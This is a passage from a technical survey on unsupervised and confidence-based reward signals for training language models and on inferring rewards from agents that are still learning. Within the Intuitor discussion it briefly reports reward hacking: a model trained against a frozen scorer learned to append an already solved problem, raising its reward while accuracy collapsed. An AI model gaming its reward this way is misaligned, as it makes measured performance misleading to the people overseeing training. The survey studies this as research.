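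Novelty bonuses work in the opposite direction from confidence rewards. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A count-based bonus would give C the largest reward, which would shrink as the model tried C more often. Majority voting would usually reward only A, and A's lead would grow each time the model learned from that reward.

### How training sharpens the model's first guess

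He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed where this feedback leads. They start from a standard training objective, which rewards the model $\pi$ but penalises it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a fixed reward, the best policy is

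$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is the log-probability of the answer and $\beta = 1$, the exponential equals the answer's current probability, so each probability is squared and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The table shows what happens if each round starts from the previous round's result.

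| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 98%. If B is correct, the same training reduces accuracy from 30% to 2%.

He and colleagues proved that, with majority voting, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if this answer keeps its majority and every update makes some progress. They give only a proof sketch for rewards based on low entropy or high probability. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because a response can have high self-certainty without being probable, but they expect this reward to sharpen the model as well.

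They also trained Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. In two of the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and in the third it changed from right to wrong.

Sharpening can still raise average accuracy when the model's most probable answer is usually wrong. Suppose a test has many questions, each with the answer probabilities above, and A is correct on a third of them and B on the rest. Average accuracy starts at 36.7%, rises to 37.7% after one round, falls to 36.3% after two and approaches 33.3%. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that further training will help.

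### When training collapses

He et al. found a much larger rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the answer key, but the model's accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising. They varied four training settings across five confidence rewards, and nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

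Drawing more responses per question makes the majority vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 responses the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response instead produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy or high average log-probability led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

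To determine when a model collapses, He and colleagues measure reward accuracy, the share of responses that receive the same reward as they would from the answer key. They count a model as collapsed when this share falls below 1%, which in practice means nearly all its responses agree on a wrong answer. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not cause this, because problems with a correct initial majority would stay correct. The majority answer must therefore change on many problems during training. He and colleagues confirmed their assumption that this answer stays stable on single problems, but the assumption apparently fails when one network learns from thousands of problems at once.

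Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took more steps to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, so the number of steps can serve as a test to predict that gain. With settings chosen to speed up the test, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Calculating reward accuracy as He and colleagues define it requires correct answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

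Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Training directly on 40 AMC problems, as in test-time reinforcement learning, was also stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing much elsewhere.

A harsher test used 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Within 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the model still improved on AIME and AMC, so the improvement cannot have come from correct labels.

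### The strongest positive results

Zuo and colleagues reported some of the largest gains. Test-time training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The trained model also outperformed the untrained model's majority vote. He and colleagues report that single responses from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained model. They label the test AIME 2024, but the 68.1% matches Zuo and colleagues' result for AMC. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem in isolation could not produce this gain either, so training on some problems must have improved the answers to others.

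Zuo and colleagues point out that wrong labels can still produce many correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received 0. This doesn't explain how the model learned the right answers, because when the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

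Part of the improvement probably came from more focused output. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. A model that fails about three-quarters of the easiest problems may well be rambling or repeating itself, which training can correct without teaching any mathematics.

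Zhao and colleagues tested Intuitor on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They trained each model in the table below on mathematics problems, once with self-certainty and once with the answer key. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before | Self-certainty | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
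| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT, mathematics | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

The OLMo result is especially useful because OLMo's developers published its training data, so researchers can check whether it contained the test problems. Intuitor depended on the model's existing abilities, and it failed to lift Llama-3.2-3B-Base from near-zero accuracy. It also depended on continually updating the model that computes self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model instead, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed.

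*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) used a reward based on the model's gradients to raise the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B from 42.58% to 69.77%. Such gains in Qwen models are hard to interpret because these models can also improve with rewards that contain no information.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, initially 49.4%, rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 27.1 when they used majority-vote labels, 24.1 when they rewarded only wrong answers, and 21.4 when they assigned rewards by coin toss. The accuracy of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell with such rewards.

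Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code, and these responses were more often correct than the others. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Shao and colleagues obtained much of the benefit of training without it by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

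Random rewards can amplify a habit because the training algorithm, GRPO, clips its updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, rewards can't move it any further in that direction. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping also limits how far penalties can lower either probability, so the net effect favours tokens that were already likely. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out over time, because GRPO scores each response relative to the average for its group. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the results varied by chance between runs and the consistent improvement disappeared.

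They also applied test-time reinforcement learning to ten models and found that, with few exceptions, it helped only the Qwen models. Zuo and colleagues responded by testing more model families, and report that scores on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 61.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 40.8% to 51.0% for a Mistral model. The two groups used different prompts and settings, which may explain the disagreement. For now, it seems safest to treat the method's success outside Qwen as real but sensitive to the set-up.

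Later studies dispute what random rewards bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen gains mainly to test problems that had leaked into the model's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, are consistent with this. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random rewards activate memorised answers.

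Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since one sentence about Python produced a large gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which can stabilise training but can't replace an informative reward.

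*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives evidence that the input matters too. An OLMo-2 model received random rewards for responding to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can elicit a useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

Random rewards are therefore a good control for any claim that confidence has replaced the answer key, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using them this way. Intuitor passes one such test, because in Zhao and colleagues' set-up self-certainty improved Qwen2.5-3B while random rewards severely damaged it.

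### Correcting a confident mistake

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The most common answer in a small sample may not be the one the model gives most often, or the model's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more responses corrects only the first problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards information about the less common answers, one of which may be correct. But reweighting the votes cannot reliably identify the correct answer if the model assigns it a low probability.

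A consistently wrong majority is also more harmful than random noise, because a model can trigger the wrong label by repeating its most common answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop progress or cause collapse. In one study it cites, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors.

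Correcting such a mistake requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes over successive rounds until a check with an external tool overturns it. He and colleagues tried a simpler check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They had the model judge its own solutions against written rules, which were to use every number exactly once and reach the target. This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability, but the researchers had written the definition of success into the prompt.

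## Inferring rewards from an agent that is still learning

A purely curious agent reveals nothing about the task beyond what the environment already does. An agent that receives the extrinsic reward can reveal more, even if the observer can't see that reward. Suppose a diner moves to a new town and tries its restaurants. A neighbour can see where the diner eats each evening but not how much they enjoy the food. The diner's enjoyment affects where they eat next, so their visits are evidence of their tastes. The first premise of the information argument is false here, because the diner chooses using a reward that depends on $R$. How much the neighbour can learn depends on how the diner explores.

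### Why optimal behaviour leaves the reward open

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the standard version of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good, and every positive multiple of the true reward.

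Ruling out such trivial cases doesn't settle the matter. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. Such an expert takes every action with some probability and favours the better ones. Even if the observer knows its policy $\pi$ exactly, they can pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

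$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s')$$

will make $\pi$ optimal. The behaviour therefore leaves one free number per state. The terms in $v$ are a case of potential-based shaping.

In the five-cell corridor, let $v$ be 10 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, and add the terms in $v$ to the designer's reward. The agent now loses 9 when it enters cell 3 and gains 10 when it leaves. The gain comes one step later, so discounting by $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces it to 9, which cancels the loss. The best policy is still to walk right, and an observer can't tell the two rewards apart.

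The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose someone installs a one-way gate behind cell 3, so that an agent trying to step left from there stays where it is. The altered reward still gives 10 for that action, so an agent trained on it would push against the gate forever, while an agent trained on the designer's reward would walk on to cell 5. The ambiguity therefore matters to an observer who wants to use the reward elsewhere, though not to one who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same corridor.

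Observing a second expert can help identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues study two experts who share a reward but have different environments or discount factors. They show that the reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In some environments, observing one patient expert and one impatient expert is enough. However, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the experts do, no number of experts is enough.

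The ambiguity is most severe in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, or arms, and its choices don't affect what is available later. An optimal agent pulls the best arm every time, so the observer learns that the other arms are worse but not how much worse.

An agent that does not yet know which arm is best has to try the others. Russell (1998) asked in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". This seems promising for the restaurant-goer. A place they abandon after two visits was probably much worse than their favourite, while one they return to for months before giving it up was probably nearly as good.

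### The inverse bandit problem

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) formalized this intuition in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. A demonstrator plays a bandit with $K$ arms for $T$ rounds. Arm $i$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu_i$, and its gap is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean. The observer sees which arm the demonstrator pulls in each round but none of the rewards, and has to estimate every $\mu_i$. Raising all the means by the same amount would not change how a sensible demonstrator behaves, so Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the value of $\mu^*$, though not which arm it belongs to. The observer then only has to estimate the gaps. Ranking the arms is much easier, since good demonstrators pull better arms more often.

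Their first result is a limit that applies to any demonstrator and any method of estimation. It concerns arms that pay either 0 or 1, with means between 1/4 and 3/4. For each inferior arm $i$ in such a bandit, there is a second bandit such that no method can estimate the arm well in both. In at least one of them, the expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\, 1\right),$$

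where $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of times that the demonstrator pulls arm $i$ in the first bandit. The reason is that the observer can't know more about an arm than the demonstrator does. Even someone who saw every payment would have only $n_i$ samples from the arm, and the average of $n_i$ samples has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$.

This creates a conflict between a demonstrator's performance and its usefulness to the observer. With two arms, the demonstrator's expected regret is $\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[n]$, the gap times the expected number of pulls of the weaker arm. The smallest achievable error is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/\text{regret}}$. Halving this error requires four times as much regret. An expert that never pulls the weaker arm has no regret and gives the observer no information about the gap.

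A better estimate of the rewards requires more exploration, but exploration alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues show this with explore-then-commit, a common strategy in which the demonstrator pulls arms at random for a fixed period, proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and then stays with the arm that has the highest average reward. With $T = 10{,}000$, the random period might last 464 rounds. The demonstrator's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so by the usual standard it learns successfully. However, it would make the same random pulls whatever rewards the arms gave. Only its final choice depends on the rewards, and that choice shows which arm looked best but almost nothing about how close the others came.

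During those 464 rounds, the demonstrator reveals no more about the rewards than a purely curious agent would. An observer can estimate the size of a gap only if the demonstrator's exploration depends on the rewards it finds, for example if it gives up on bad arms sooner than on mediocre ones.

### Reading the gap from the moment of switching

Two standard bandit algorithms do respond in this way. Both keep an average payment $\bar\mu_i$ for each arm and a confidence width, which measures how uncertain that average still is:

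$$C_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_i}}.$$

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm always pulls the arm with the largest $\bar\mu_i + C_i$. An arm can have a high total because it has given high rewards or because the demonstrator has seldom tried it. As the demonstrator pulls an arm, the arm's width $C_i$ shrinks, and eventually another arm has a larger total.

These changes of lead make it possible to infer the gap. Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2. When the demonstrator pulls arm 2, arm 2 must have the larger total, so $\bar\mu_1 - \bar\mu_2 \le C_2 - C_1$. When it goes back to arm 1, the inequality is reversed. Very little has changed between the two rounds, so at the switch

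$$\bar\mu_1 - \bar\mu_2 \approx C_2 - C_1.$$

The observer can't see the averages on the left but can calculate the widths on the right by counting pulls. Guo and colleagues apply this formula at the last round in which the demonstrator pulls the weaker arm before returning to the better one.

Suppose a UCB demonstrator plays two arms for 10,000 rounds and pulls the weaker one 100 times. Since $2\log 10{,}000 \approx 18.42$, the weaker arm's width after its last pull is $\sqrt{18.42/100} \approx 0.43$. If that pull came near the end, the stronger arm had about 9,900 pulls and a width of $\sqrt{18.42/9{,}900} \approx 0.04$. The estimated gap is the difference between the two widths, about 0.39.

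Strictly, the procedure uses the widths at the switching round, so the observer has to check when the demonstrator last pulled the weaker arm. The timing makes little difference in this example. Towards the end of such a run, the demonstrator tries the weaker arm about once every thousand rounds, and if its last try came in round 9,000, the estimate would be 0.38. Chance matters more, because the average of 100 payments between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.05, and any error in the demonstrator's average carries over to the observer's estimate.

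The second algorithm, successive elimination, pulls all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm when its average falls more than two widths below the best. The dropped arm and the best arm have then had the same number of pulls, so they have the same width and the estimated gap is $2C_i$. If the demonstrator drops the weaker arm after 100 pulls, the estimate is 0.86, more than twice the estimate for UCB.

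In both cases, the agent pulls one arm 100 times and the other 9,900 times, so an observer who looks only at the totals can't tell a gap of 0.39 from one of 0.86. The order of the pulls shows which algorithm the agent used, because elimination makes all its pulls of the weaker arm within the first 200 rounds, whereas UCB keeps returning to it. Guo and colleagues also tested a universal formula that converts pull counts into gaps with a single constant. Its error doesn't shrink to zero however long the demonstration lasts.

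Their estimators have an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(n\sqrt{K})/n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of pulls of the arm. This matches the lower bound up to the logarithm, so an observer who knows the algorithm does almost as well as one who sees the rewards. An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its confidence widths can recover the gaps up to a common scale. They could conclude, for instance, that one arm's gap is twice another's, and such ratios are often sufficient.

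The error falls very slowly with time because an efficient demonstrator pulls an inferior arm a number of times proportional to $\log T$. Halving the error in the example would require 400 pulls of the weaker arm instead of 100, so the demonstration would have to last about $10^{16}$ rounds instead of $10^4$. Guo and colleagues therefore also study demonstrators with wider confidence widths, whose regret grows as a power of $T$. These demonstrators provide more information, but one that cares about its own reward has no reason to explore that much.

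Simulations with two arms confirmed the trade-off, with the squared error falling in inverse proportion to regret. In a more realistic test, the arms were 20 battery-charging protocols, and the rewards were battery lifetimes drawn from distributions that the researchers had fitted to real and simulated data. Their estimates of the lifetimes improved as the demonstration got longer. Protocols with larger gaps were generally harder to estimate because the demonstrator stopped choosing them sooner. The test shows that the method can handle a moderately large number of arms, although a laboratory would normally have records of the lifetimes and would not need to infer them.

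### Agents whose actions have later consequences

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action changes what the agent can do next, so a single choice reflects the expected value of everything that follows. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, extended Russell's idea to this setting before the bandit results appeared. They assume that the learner goes through a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ and that each improves on the one before in a specific way, called soft policy improvement:

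$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ is the expected return, including a bonus for varied behaviour, if the learner takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi_1$ afterwards. The number $\alpha$ determines how strongly the learner favours better actions.

An observer who knows two successive policies, $\alpha$ and the dynamics can run this calculation backwards. The result is

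$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\Vert\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big].$$

If the learner faces a single choice with no later consequences, only the first term matters. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a learner that now picks one action 80% of the time and the other 20% must value the first action $0.3 \log 4 \approx 0.42$ more than the second. The second term corrects for $\pi_2$ being a response to the future under $\pi_1$ rather than under $\pi_2$ itself.

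The recovered $\bar r$ equals the true reward up to shaping, the same ambiguity that remains after watching an expert who maximises reward plus entropy. Unlike the expert, the learner doesn't have to perform well. In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues started with a learner that moved at random and scored −19.7. After one improvement it scored 0.72. From these two policies alone, the observer recovered a reward that led to the best possible score of 5.68. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can also remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

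In practice, observers see actions and have to estimate the policies. Jacq and colleagues fit a policy to each batch of observed behaviour, then look for one reward that explains all the changes between batches, allowing different shaping for each change. They tested this on learners that used four methods, with 1,000 observed actions per update. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with $\alpha = 0.7$, although the scores used a true value of 0.3.

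| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners. It did slightly worse than the Q-learner, but that difference was well within the variation between runs. The method thus tolerates some errors in its model of how the learner improves.

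On simulated robots, the observer watched a learner's early progress, inferred a reward from it, and then trained on that reward. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged walker. It started from a copy of the learner's last policy, which left plenty of room to improve because the learner had stopped early. But copying alone would have scored only about 1, and the observer never saw the true reward.

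With a one-legged hopping robot, the method scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell so often early in training that lying on the ground looked rewarding. If so, the error came from the method's assumption that a learner intends whatever it does more of.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make a different assumption about how the learner changes. Their learner adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of its policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \omega \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Each update then has the form

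$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, \nabla_\theta \psi(\theta_t)\, \omega,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now the size of the step and $\psi(\theta)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to encounter. If turning up a parameter would bring the agent to the goal more often, and the learner keeps turning it up, then the goal probably has a positive weight. The observer finds the weights that best fit all the updates by least squares. If the step sizes are unknown, doubling every step has the same effect as doubling every weight, so only the relative weights can be recovered.

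This approach suits learners that make mistakes, because it doesn't require every update to be an improvement. In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, the observer could recover the reward weights from a single update when it estimated the gradients accurately, and several updates compensated for noisier estimates. Ramponi and colleagues compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner. Their own method recovered the weights for all four, including learners that don't follow gradients. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient-based learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

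The newer method also found a useful reward for the hopping robot, but the comparison was uneven. Ramponi and colleagues supplied two features, one for the distance moved and one for the effort spent, so the observer only had to find the balance between them. The older method had to learn its reward with a neural network that had no built-in information about hopping. Rolland and colleagues prove that a smaller set of features makes a reward easier to identify, but choosing those features already specifies part of the goal.

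### What a learner's behaviour can identify in general

All these methods depend on knowing roughly how the learner learns, but an observer doesn't know people's update rules. A service that recommends films, for example, has to infer the tastes of users who are still discovering them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can recover under weaker assumptions.

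Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner can use any method, as long as its average regret per round shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$, where $\hat R_t$ is its current estimate of the rewards, which gradually approaches the true rewards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the action it thinks is best. The observer updates its own estimate of the rewards every round and succeeds if its average error shrinks to zero. They found the same pattern of results for problems with one state and with many.

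| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true reward would produce | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The impossibility proof uses a learner that picks action 1 in every round. With four actions, this learner has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) or all 0.25. It behaves identically in both cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them, and watching for longer doesn't help.

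This is consistent with the bandit results, because a UCB demonstrator has to try every arm and so couldn't behave this way. The learner in the proof happens to start with the right action, which the definition of no regret allows. The estimates in the bandit examples were possible because the observer knew the learner's rule for exploring. Knowing only that the learner eventually does well is not enough.

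The positive result for no-regret learners is also modest. In each round, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for all others. If the learner's total regret is at most 50 in a one-state problem with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acted on these predictions would have a regret of at most 51. The agent would copy the learner one step behind and find the best action, but the predicted reward would be of little use in a different environment.

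A Boltzmann learner reveals much more because it keeps making mistakes, at a rate that depends on how much reward they lose. If it chooses three actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the second action must be worth $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ less than the first, and the third $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ less. The observer can therefore infer these differences by counting actions, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works even though the early counts reflect the learner's mistaken estimates. In problems with many states, the guarantee gives more weight to states that the learner visits often. The observer needs to know $\beta$, because doubling it and halving all the rewards would produce the same behaviour.

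A Boltzmann learner is very informative, but it performs poorly. Suppose it faces the two arms from the earlier example, with a gap of 0.39, and $\beta = 5$. Even once it knows the true rewards, it pulls the weaker arm about 12% of the time, or some 1,250 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for UCB. Its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so it isn't a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this model describes an inability to choose optimally, not exploration. The positive result is therefore useful mainly if people err in this regular way.

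Two of the entries for Boltzmann learners are still conjectures, but in a one-state problem, accurate reward estimates already lead to good choices. If the estimate for every action is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the action that looks best is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true best. The conjectures concern sharper guarantees, in which the total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and, unlike the proved bound, doesn't get worse when the learner rarely takes some of its actions.

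### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

The error for a Boltzmann learner has two parts, because the observer may misjudge what the learner believes and the learner may be wrong about the rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) addresses only the first part and aims to recover the gaps that the learner currently believes in. If the new resident had one bad meal at an excellent restaurant and never went back, the method would aim to recover the resident's low opinion of it.

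Petriconi and colleagues study learners that choose at random, a case that Guo and colleagues had left open. The best-known example is Thompson sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability that, given its beliefs, this arm is the best. These probabilities are awkward to invert exactly, so Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation,

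$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate for arm $a$, $\sigma_a$ its uncertainty, $v$ a fixed increasing function such as the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ a number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In their setting, $\sigma_a$ depends only on the learner's starting uncertainty, the noise in the payments and the pulls so far. An observer who knows the first two can calculate it. The believed gap between arm $a$ and the most-pulled arm $b$ is then

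$$\hat\Delta_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a).$$

The formula is reliable only while the learner is undecided. For two arms with $\sigma = 0.1$ each and the normal distribution for $v$, the believed gap is 0.168 if the learner picks the better-looking arm 80% of the time, and 0.175 if it does so 80.9% of the time. At 99% the gap is 0.465, and at 99.9% it is 0.618. The same increase of 0.9 percentage points changes the estimate over 20 times as much near certainty, so a small error in the observed probabilities there can make the estimate badly wrong.

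Petriconi and colleagues therefore apply the formula only in rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than its usual favourite and both arms have a probability of at least $\gamma$ (here a threshold, not the discount factor). A higher threshold makes each estimate more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the two arms must together have at least 80% of the probability, so the learner has to be undecided between two arms, however many there are. As it settles on a favourite, the share of usable rounds approaches zero.

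The main error measure multiplies the average error in usable rounds by the share of rounds that are usable. It can fall simply because the learner has settled on an arm, which leaves fewer usable rounds. In simulations with four arms, the combined measure kept falling after the average error in usable rounds had levelled off, even though the observer was no longer learning about the rejected arms.

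An observer also can't see the learner's choice probabilities directly, because each round shows only one choice. One solution is to watch a learner that updates its beliefs in batches and keeps its probabilities fixed in between, so the observer can estimate them from how often it chooses each arm. With four arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 1,000, every observed frequency is within about 0.064 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. Larger batches give better estimates but slow down the learner.

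In further simulations, Petriconi and colleagues supplied the exact probabilities and applied the formula to Thompson sampling and two other randomised algorithms that the formula doesn't describe exactly. The errors stayed bounded, so the observer doesn't need to know the learner's exact rule, as long as it is similar enough to the assumed one. The observer still has to assume that the learner tries inferior-looking arms only because it is unsure of their rewards. If the learner also enjoyed novelty for its own sake, the formula would count that enjoyment as part of the reward the learner expected from the arms.

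## Telling curiosity apart from preference in observed behaviour

A demonstrator can seek both novelty and extrinsic reward. Suppose it maximises its extrinsic reward plus $\eta$ times a novelty bonus, the weighted sum that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for training curious agents. An observer who sees only the demonstrator's behaviour has to infer how much each motive contributed.

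### Eight evenings in the library

A guest in a large house spends every evening in either the kitchen or the library. After 99 evenings in the kitchen, the guest tries the library for the first time and returns on each of the next seven evenings. Let $u_K$ and $u_L$ be how much the guest likes the kitchen and the library. Each room also has a novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, the form of count bonus used in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), where $N$ is the number of earlier visits to that room. Each evening the guest picks the room with the higher total of liking and weighted bonus.

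The guest may like the library, with $u_L = 1$, $u_K = 0$ and $\eta = 0$. Curiosity would explain the behaviour equally well. If both rooms are worth 0 and $\eta = 1$, the library's bonus falls from 1 on the first evening to 0.35 on the eighth, which is still above the kitchen's 0.1. The guest may also want to be in the kitchen but keep taking the wrong corridor.

A mix of curiosity and preference also fits these visits, and the guest's real preference could be the opposite of the apparent one. From the eighth visit, we can infer only that $u_K - u_L$ is at most $(0.354 - 0.1)\,\eta = 0.254\,\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, the guest could like the kitchen better by 0.25 and still spend all eight evenings in the library.

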